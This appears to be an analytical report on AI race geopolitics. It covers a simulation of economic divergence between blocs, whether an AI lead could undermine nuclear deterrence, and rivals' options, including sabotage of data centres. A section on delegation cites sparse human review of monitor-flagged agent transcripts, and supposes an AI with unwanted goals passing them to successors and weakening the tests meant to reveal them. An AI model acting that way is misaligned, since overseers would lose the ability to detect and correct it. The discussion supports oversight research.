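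Many of the diverging runs also produced leads that few people would call decisive. Those that missed the 100-fold mark had an average income gap of only 1.3-fold after 20 years. Lowering the mark to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it, so hardly any runs ended just short of 100-fold. Because the logarithm of the gap grows exponentially, a gap can stay small for a long time and then grow very quickly. The logarithm of a 1.3-fold gap needs to double just over four more times for the gap to reach 100-fold. Whether that happens depends on the parameters staying constant for decades.

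A 100-fold gap is extraordinary even by the standards of people who expect a lot from AI. To reach it in 20 years from an equal start, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has annual growth reaching 15% by 2030 in its most extreme scenario. A bloc that grew that fast for 20 years while its rival did not grow at all would end up only 16 times as rich.

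### Where the 0.5 ceiling comes from

The most important number in the simulation is the upper limit on λ_x. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Drawing on work by Eth and Davidson, Sytsma then assumes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

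1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. No separate evidence supports the quarter. For the half, Sytsma cites *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown, as suggesting that better algorithms account for 40 to 60% of improvements at the frontier. The paper mainly studied image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold by 2019. It found that gains from algorithms and hardware "can be on a similar scale", a looser claim than a 40 to 60% split.

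Their own estimate for the largest training runs gives algorithms a smaller share. Between 2012 and 2018, compute grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so algorithms supplied about a fifth of the doublings. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because it leaves out the work that made new abilities possible. Using a fifth instead of a half would lower the ceiling to 0.21, and fewer than half of the simulation runs would then have assumed an explosion.

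The six-month doubling time may not hold for a leader whose stock of chips stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. In Sytsma's model, however, λ_x works without extra hardware, so it could overstate the effect of software alone.

The calculation also doesn't match the equation. It estimates how much faster the leader's technology would grow if only the leader had automated its research, which is about 0.5 a year whatever the size of the lead. In the simulation, however, λ_x multiplies the existing gap. A leader with technology 20 times as good as its rival's would pull away at 1.5 a year, nearly three times the rate Sytsma calculated, and would keep accelerating even after the rival had automated too.

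There is even less evidence for the other feedbacks. Sytsma lets β and ρ vary from 0 to 1 because there are no historical cases to measure. The upper end of μ corresponds to spending 10% of output on AI infrastructure, about what all American state and local governments spend in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of estimating when progress becomes self-sustaining with economic feedback included.

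### Trying to stop the leader at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. Full-stack denial limits the leader's access to advanced compute and slows its building of infrastructure. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on platforms. Sytsma applied these policies only to runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap.

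| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided by year 20, with an explosion | Without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial cuts both what the leader learns from deployment and what it reinvests in hardware by 30%, and makes chip shortages limit the leader more. This is usually enough when the lead depends on income and hardware, although the 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. When denial fails in those runs, it still delays the 100-fold gap by an average of 6.9 years, compared with 1.3 years in an explosion.

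The policies do poorly against an explosion in large part because they reduce λ_x so little. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, which makes it negative only in runs where it started below 0.06. If λ_x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, that is 12% of cases, close to the 11.5% in the table. Medium denial lowers it by 0.04 and weak denial by 0.02, which would cover 8% and 4%. The match is not exact because runs with a small λ_x are less likely to reach a 100-fold gap. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think that an explosion is unstoppable. It shows that policies which barely reduce self-reinforcing research rarely stop an explosion, but it doesn't estimate how much a real policy would reduce that research.

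Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. When strong denial starts early, it prevents a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of explosion cases, roughly twice its success rate when it starts at a fivefold gap. But in these equations, a policy that cannot reverse the growth of a fivefold lead cannot reverse the growth of a twofold one either. Starting earlier leaves the gap further from 100-fold, so more runs pass year 20 without reaching it, and the simulation counts those runs as successes. In cases without an explosion, strength matters too, since strong denial works three times as often as weak denial when both start at a fivefold gap.

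In the simulation, these policies also do the follower no harm. To match that in practice, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have to block much of the leader's hardware investment without losing its own suppliers, customers or allies. The online summary suggests that export controls on frontier AI may not be enough, because China could gain an advantage by using AI more widely and building infrastructure faster. The simulation doesn't cover that scenario, because its leader never starts behind in any of the three areas.

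### What two isolated blocs leave out

The blocs do not explicitly trade with each other. Sytsma uses the λ terms to represent imitation and the spread of technology, so the follower cannot decide to import more AI services. The leader also cannot lose its advantage through its own sales, which Davidson thought was the most likely way to lose it. If the leader exported AI-intensive products, the follower might grow richer but have less reason to develop its own technology.

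Exchange between blocs can also help the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a competition in which neither leading bloc's advances generate enough further advances to keep its progress growing. Transfer between the blocs pushes the whole network over that threshold, so that each advance leads to about 1.15 more on average and AGI arrives after about nine years. In this scenario, a leader that sealed itself off would lose the feedback driving its own progress. The scenario is illustrative, but Sytsma's equations cannot produce it, because in them catching up only closes the gap and never speeds up both blocs.

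Sytsma's model also has no wars and no third countries for either side to recruit. It assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. It leaves out most political responses, including any objections from people inside the leading bloc to how their government used or shared the new wealth. Sytsma did test one simplification, that AI can fully replace human labour, and found that relaxing it would change how quickly a lead shows up in income but would not necessarily prevent a decisive lead.

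The online summary describes the 82 runs without an explosion as having reached "permanent economic dominance", but the full report says such advantages need not be permanent, because conditions can change and rivals can contest them. Each run stops after 20 years, and its parameters stay fixed unless the follower intervenes.

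## How quickly could a research lead become military superiority?

In Sytsma's simulation, two blocs compete for 20 years without fighting. A real government with much better AI than its rivals might disarm them if it could, rather than wait to outgrow them. But today's leads last months, and armed forces usually need years to turn an invention into something they can fight with. A short lead matters much more militarily if AI can also shorten that delay.

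### From a better model to a weapon in service

AI research helps with some of the steps towards a usable weapon far more than with others.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, simulations, drawings, software | Physical experiments |
| Testing | Simulated trials, analysis of results | Test flights, firings and sea trials |
| Production | Planning, paperwork, control software | Building factories, getting materials, assembly |
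| Training | Simulators, instruction | Exercises with real crews and equipment |
| Doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) | Comparing thousands of battle plans | Persuading officers to give up familiar roles |
| Deployment | Logistics, software updates | Moving ships and aircraft, launching satellites |

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper mainly from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, consider military problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding algorithms that break codes. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might cost $1 million for each promising idea, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, AI would be cheaper even if each of its attempts were a million times less likely to succeed. The paper also lists new ways of identifying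 undersea vehicles, but someone would have to test those at sea.

Hardware takes much longer to develop and produce. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Suppose a weapon needs three years of design, two of testing, five of production and two of training, or twelve in all. If AI made design ten times faster and halved the testing time, the weapon would still take 8.3 years.

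AI could also make weapons cheaper, so a country could afford many more of them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51% on producing what they sell.

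If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold drop would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80%. Some of that is possible, because production includes engineers' time and expensive components. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Still, a tenfold drop without better robots looks optimistic.

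The quickest gains would come from new software for existing weapons. A person flies the American MQ-9 Reaper drone by remote control, and a version that flew itself could look the same from outside. An air force could upgrade a whole fleet this way without building new aircraft, though it would still need to test the software and learn how to use it.

### How long earlier military leads lasted

The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. The American nuclear monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin or communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia. The United States had only a few dozen bombs when the blockade began in June 1948, and it supplied the city by air for nearly a year instead of using them. The bombs may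 have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have attempted one.

The United States kept its advantage after losing its nuclear monopoly, because the Soviet Union also needed aircraft that could reach American territory. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* dates this advantage from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. The American government knew it was temporary, and some senior officers wanted to attack before it ended. President Eisenhower objected to the expected deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The idea of attacking never got beyond a strategy exercise.

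Rivals have copied some weapons quickly. In December 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose speed and many heavy guns let it outclass every other warship. Germany completed its first comparable ship less than three years later, in October 1909. Britain kept the larger fleet until war came in 1914 by building more ships rather than by keeping the design to itself. The new design had also made Britain's many older battleships obsolete, which wiped out much of its initial lead.

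Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, took far longer to copy. The first American one, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. The delay was not due to a lack of theory, since the American designers had relied partly on mathematics that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published in Moscow in 1962. In 2019, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* still described the United States as unrivalled in stealth, though China was already ahead of every country except the United States.

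*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) uses these two cases to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. It argues that weapons are now so complex that copying them saves neither time nor money. Many scholars had assumed the opposite, that a country that starts behind has an advantage because it can copy what others paid to develop. Andrea and Mauro Gilli write in War on the Rocks that extremely small mistakes can make a whole system fail or leave an aircraft vulnerable to enemy countermeasures. A country can't learn how to find and correct such mistakes from stolen blueprints.

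This is good evidence that a lead in weapons can last longer than a lead in AI, but two cases cannot establish a general rule. The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb in four years, with help from spies, although the bomb was one of the most complex projects of its time. The complexity that protects a leader also slows it down, because it has to find all the small mistakes itself. A rival that soon had equally good AI could also use it to do the same work.

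A country can also have a technology without using it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it mainly wanted the aircraft to help battleships aim. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

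Horowitz's theory gives mixed predictions for AI. Software spreads faster than hardware, and technology with commercial uses spreads faster than purely military technology, so rivals should be able to follow a leader that relies on commercial models. But only a few countries can afford the compute to train such models, and the most useful military versions might be secret. The country with the best models might also be slow to use them. In the mid-nineteenth century, countries across Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly.

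Militaries also hesitate to adopt technology they cannot test. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) says the difficulty of fully checking AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. That obstacle might matter less to a government that thought it had only months to act.

### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can buy

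Even with superior conventional forces, a leader could not dominate a country that could still destroy the leader's cities. A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that as long as major powers keep this capability, AI is unlikely to let any of them completely dominate the others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital, because willingness to risk nuclear war counts for more in such contests than wealth or conventional strength.

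The political scientist James Fearon applies the same reasoning to armies equipped with advanced AI, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker with swarms of excellent drones might win every battle, but it would still be dangerous to invade a country that could respond by destroying some of the attacker's cities.

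This protection has limits. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally could be unable to resist a leader that Russia or China could still deter. A nuclear threat is also hard to believe when the stakes are small. A government might risk nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but it probably wouldn't do so to win back lost export markets.

To escape retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival, the AI leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with all three.

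### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are generally hardest to find when they are on submarines. Submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and stay underwater for months. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet, and the oceans so noisy, that two sometimes collide without either hearing the other.

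AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that are useless separately, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and patterns that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale proposes using many radar satellites to look for the surface patterns, and laser satellites that could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. But the satellites would see each submarine only from time to time, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

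The drones may be the weakest part of this plan. Horowitz points out that small underwater vehicles have little power and limited communications, and that covering even the narrow passages some submarines must use would take very many sensors. The drones would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Defenders can jam signals, play recordings of submarines to create false targets, and keep their real submarines close to home, where they can protect them. Winter-Levy thinks finding submarines will probably remain a matter of probabilities.

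Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to finding trucks in that many images.

An attacker that locates a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can move before a weapon arrives. Suppose the launcher can drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour. During the 30 minutes that a land-based missile takes to fly between continents, the launcher could reach any point in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a missile fired from a nearby submarine arrived in ten minutes, the circle would shrink to about 140 square kilometres. The defender can enlarge the circle by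 making the launcher faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area. An attacker that could track the launcher continuously and redirect its missiles in flight would avoid the problem, but it would have to do this for every launcher at once.

Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap and don't require good AI, such as putting nets over roads, building fake launchers or interfering with satellites. A defender with good AI could do more. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection by acting as a "fog of war machine". For example, it could work out which false signals would best fool an attacker's sensors. An attacker could train its own AI on earlier deceptions, but it might not know about the ones that had fooled it.

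### How good a first strike would have to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main reply to the idea of an AI-enabled first strike is that a leader would need to be almost certain of destroying its rival's whole arsenal. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) gives the example of a 95% effective strike against 200 warheads, which would leave ten on average, enough to kill millions of people if they reached large cities.

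If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Warheads don't survive or get destroyed independently, because many sit on the same submarine. Suppose the 200 warheads are on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads is still ten, but the chance that none survives rises to 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least 20 remain. A problem that affects every target, such as a decoy that fools all the attacker's sensors, would be even worse for the attacker.

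The attacker also could not be sure that its estimate was right. It could test a missile or a detection program separately, but it could not rehearse the whole attack against the rival's real forces. Fearon contrasts this with running a national air traffic system, which is also complicated but which people can test and improve as they use it. A president told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would have to decide whether to attack and risk losing several cities if the system was wrong.

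Strategists disagree about whether the standard must be this high. Many academic theorists argue that once a few warheads are likely to get through, it hardly matters whether the attacker has destroyed 50% or 90% of the rest. American policy, however, has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, the ability to launch a 95% effective strike could matter even if no sane leader would use it in peacetime. In a crisis, the stronger side would have less to lose, so its threats to escalate might be more convincing. That would give it a real advantage in bargaining, but far from enough to dictate terms.

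### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could reduce how effective a first strike needs to be. If a strike destroyed 95% of the original 200 warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the rest, one would get through on average, and the chance that none did would rise to about 37%. If the strike destroyed 99%, that chance would be 82%. The possibility of combining imperfect systems to achieve what none could alone is one of the better arguments for taking AI-enabled first strikes seriously.

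Getting to 90% would be very hard. Interceptors have less than half an hour to find and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and attackers can surround real warheads with cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Stopping a missile has always cost more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while the follower still paid $1 million per missile, the follower could no longer restore the balance by building more missiles. But this requires a hundredfold cost reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. With a tenfold reduction, an interceptor would cost the same as a missile, and the follower could still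 gain by adding decoys. Pimpale's plan also involves tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, which other countries would see long before the system was ready.

A perfect shield against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles. A desperate country might also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never stopped. Nuclear weapons are harder to get and easier to detect than drugs, but a smuggler would need to succeed only a few times.

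### Cyber operations and command networks

Cyber weapons are software, so whoever leads in AI research could produce and deploy them without factories. Frontier models are already good at some of the work, such as breaking into simulated corporate networks and exploiting known software flaws. In American and British tests this summer, the strongest American models did far better at both than the Chinese model Kimi K3.

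Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. They can examine those systems openly, and a flaw is no longer useful to attackers once defenders repair it. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and defenders often take months to update old equipment. Winter-Levy considers it an open question which side will gain more overall.

The answer might matter less if one country had much better AI than another. A defender relying on the weaker model could miss flaws that its rival would exploit using the stronger one, or dismiss them as harmless. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models suggests that this could already happen with ordinary software. But the country that was behind would be much safer if it could buy or steal access to the leader's model, and disconnecting its most important systems from outside networks would make them harder to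 attack.

Nuclear command networks are much harder targets than corporate ones. The American network alone includes more than 150 systems, and nuclear powers use different software, separate communication channels and some bunkers 700 metres underground. Some equipment may still be analogue, though Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) that replacing it with digital systems could create new weaknesses. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. It could test its program only on a copy of the network, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

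Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, according to most accounts, could pass launch authority to local commanders if the leadership stopped responding.

Winter-Levy still thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command network. An attack that delayed an order by an hour could give the attacker's missiles time to reach launchers that would otherwise have fired. Pimpale also thinks AI is unlikely to let an attacker take over early-warning systems outright, but might help the attacker confuse or delay them. Cyber operations would therefore be most dangerous as part of a larger attack, and the attacker would still have to find the defender's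 weapons.

Cyber attacks on a country's banks, factories or conventional forces could give a leader in AI research large advantages much sooner. These might help it win a war against a country without nuclear weapons. But cyber operations have a poor record of making nuclear-armed countries change their policies, because the attacks do damage without removing the threat of retaliation.

### A dangerous window before rivals adapt

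In the most worrying case, the leader could rely on the satellites, listening posts and accurate missiles it already has. If automated research suddenly produced AI that could extract far more from the information its satellites and listening posts collect, the leader might learn within weeks where most of a rival's launchers were. Better analysis of existing data would not alert the rival the way new satellites and interceptors would. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could give the leader this kind of temporary advantage, and that this scenario is the one most likely to change their conclusions.

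The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, perhaps because it did not understand how exposed it was. The Americans never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet weapon at once, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can remain vulnerable for years.

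Automated research could create more such periods by moving faster than military equipment can change. Navies expect to use submarines designed today until late in this century. If AI compressed ten years of progress in detection into one, a rival could not redesign and rebuild its fleet in time. Generous and colleagues doubt that modifications could always keep pace, and suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including weapons the United States developed but never deployed. A method for finding submarines would not help against a weapon that does not depend on them.

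Even so, within a window of a few months, the leader would have to check the AI's findings, plan simultaneous attacks on hundreds of targets, train people to carry them out and persuade a government to start a nuclear war. AI could do much of the planning, but it could not remove the doubt about whether an untried attack would work. Persuading a government may be easier than it once was. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, though the leader would need enough of those missiles ready.

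A lead of a few months therefore looks too short for the kind of strike that Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a rational government would require. Better analysis and cyber attacks could arrive quickly but would probably leave some warheads intact. The satellites, drones and interceptors needed to deal with those warheads would take years to build, and rivals would be able to see the work. That conclusion would be much weaker if factories and robots could multiply as fast as Davidson and Kokotajlo think possible. It also depends on rivals noticing the danger and responding, which they could do partly by adding targets. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their nuclear forces, including by deploying more long-range weapons. Doubling an arsenal from 200 warheads to 400 would raise the average number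 that survive a 95% effective strike from ten to 20.

A rival that had no time to build anything could adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. This could protect missiles whose locations the leader had discovered, unless the leader had disabled the sensors. But it would leave only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

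## How would rivals respond to a lead they could not match?

A government or company that expects to lose the race in AI research can speed up its own work, steal the leader's, find partners, sabotage the leader or bargain for a slowdown. Its choice depends heavily on how valuable it thinks second place would be. A nuclear power that fears a rival's AI can also build more warheads or decide to fire sooner, which helps it survive an attack but doesn't stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

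### Racing harder, stealing and finding partners

Racing harder makes most sense for a country that has spread its chips across many projects. In an essay for Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Four Chinese laboratories of that size would together have slightly more compute than the American one, so China could cancel a single company's hardware advantage by merging projects, using the chips it already has. Merging would end the competition between its laboratories, which took turns producing the best Chinese model in 2025 and 2026. The United States could also merge its projects, and Parrack thinks it has nine times China's total compute (the AI Futures Project estimated five times).

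A less expensive response is to steal the leader's technology. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can take most of it overnight by copying model weights or research secrets. But a rival with fewer chips has to steal repeatedly to keep up, and the leader's AI gets better at stopping intrusions.

Countries with little compute can look for partners. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it, but expects the superpower to build its own supply chain in "a handful of years". A delay of that length seems large, since America's leads over China have been only months long, though the paper treats it as a minor obstacle. It is harder to say whether such countries would cut off a superpower that they rely on for protection.

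The paper calls the alternative the "Vassal's Wager," in which a middle power backs one superpower and hopes it wins. The wager succeeds only if that superpower finishes first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If the first condition had a 50% chance and each of the others 80%, the wager would succeed about a quarter of the time.

### What second place is worth

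Suppose two developers each choose between caution and speed, and the prize for finishing first is worth 100. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one chooses speed, it finishes first 80% of the time. Each developer that chooses speed adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

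| A developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Chance of disaster | Expected gain if first place gets 60 and second 40 | Expected gain if first place gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Speed | Caution | 15% | 48 | 68 |
| Caution | Speed | 15% | 37 | 17 |
| Speed | Speed | 30% | 35 | 35 |

Whatever the rival does, caution is the better choice with a 60–40 split, but speed is better if the winner takes everything. In that case both choose speed and expect 35, although they could have had 50 each by both choosing caution. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this trap by its standard name, the prisoner's dilemma.

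Developers switch to racing once they believe first place is worth more than about 65% of the prize, even if they are wrong. If the true split is 60–40 but both developers think the winner takes all, they will still race, and each will lose 15 without gaining anything.

The same belief makes them accept far more danger. With a 60–40 split, racing stops being worthwhile once each fast developer adds about 11 percentage points of risk. If the winner takes all, it remains worthwhile up to 37.5 points, so both would keep racing until the chance of disaster reached 75%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials would reason this way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

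The example treats disaster as no worse than losing a winner-takes-all race. If each developer counted disaster as a loss of 100, moving fast would still be the better choice, but only by 53 to 50 against a cautious rival and by 5 to 2 against a fast one. Real developers also make this choice many times rather than once. If they can check what their rivals are doing, they can respond to a rival's caution by being cautious themselves.

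### Why the fear of losing weakens human review

A company can quietly choose speed by having people check less of the work. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call it a "handoff" when companies give AI agents the work of AI research, then the review of that work, and eventually the decisions about what to study, train and release.

Companies are under pressure to remove human steps because, under Amdahl's law, each step removed brings a bigger gain than the last. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time. Total output would probably rise by much less than fivefold, because a company can run other sessions while one waits. Still, a company that thinks a rival's early lead could become permanent will have a strong reason to reduce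 the waiting.

People already review very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that a human reviews between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions.

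A low share may not be dangerous if the monitors pick out the right cases, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. Human oversight can also be slow. In one incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. At 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000 flagged cases, though they could surely work faster in an emergency.

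People still set the overall direction of research and approve large training runs and releases. The companies expect to be able to hand over the rest in 2027 or 2028. If an AI system with unwanted goals were then running the research, it could pass those goals on to its successors and weaken the tests meant to reveal them.

Pistillo and colleagues infer the link between fear and delegation from the companies' incentives rather than measuring it. Ordinary competition for customers would also encourage delegation, even if nobody believed in a permanent lead. Companies also sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. Parrack notes that OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release over safety problems this year, losing weeks to months.

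### Sabotage as a deterrent

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, doubt that states would slow down voluntarily, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a pause. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

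*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the superpowers already face "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a term modelled on the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, because the state could dominate them if it controlled its new AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

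A rival would start with espionage. It could then secretly sabotage the project, using hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or make the finished model worse. Next it would move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

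"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that the leader could do little to protect itself. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. The cost is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, since Anthropic alone has now committed about $900 billion to purchases and leases. The extra years of construction would still matter, because both sides measure the race in months.

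#### Could a rival tell when to act?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research automation advances gradually inside private companies, so a rival would have to decide when progress had become intolerable. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not determine precisely how much the company's progress had accelerated, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally know less. The rival could therefore act too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

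Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, because at most companies a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would let a spy in. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers. In time, AI systems might carry out these inspections without revealing trade secrets. Inspections are a reasonable solution if the leader accepts them, but a rival that is refused has to guess whether the project is dangerous, and might treat the refusal itself as a reason to attack.

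#### Could it do enough damage?

Destroying one large data centre might ruin a training run, but it would not erase the research, because a company can keep copies of its models in several places. If the United States has five times China's compute, China would have to destroy 80% of American chips to reach parity. If Parrack's ratio of nine to one is right, it would have to destroy 89%. To match a single American project with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival, China would have to destroy 71% of that project's chips, and other American companies could carry on.

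A saboteur may only want to buy time, however. A six-month delay would cancel a six-month lead. Secret sabotage suits this purpose because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the victim may never suspect an attack. But sabotage that nobody notices doesn't deter anyone. To deter the leader, a rival has to show what it can do, which helps the leader find and fix the weakness.

#### Would threats escalate?

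*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. A growing lead makes that situation more likely, because the leader should get better at defending its networks. The strongest American models already beat the best Chinese one at hacking tasks by a wide margin. The rival would therefore lose its mildest options, such as hacking, first, and would lose them just as it became most worried.

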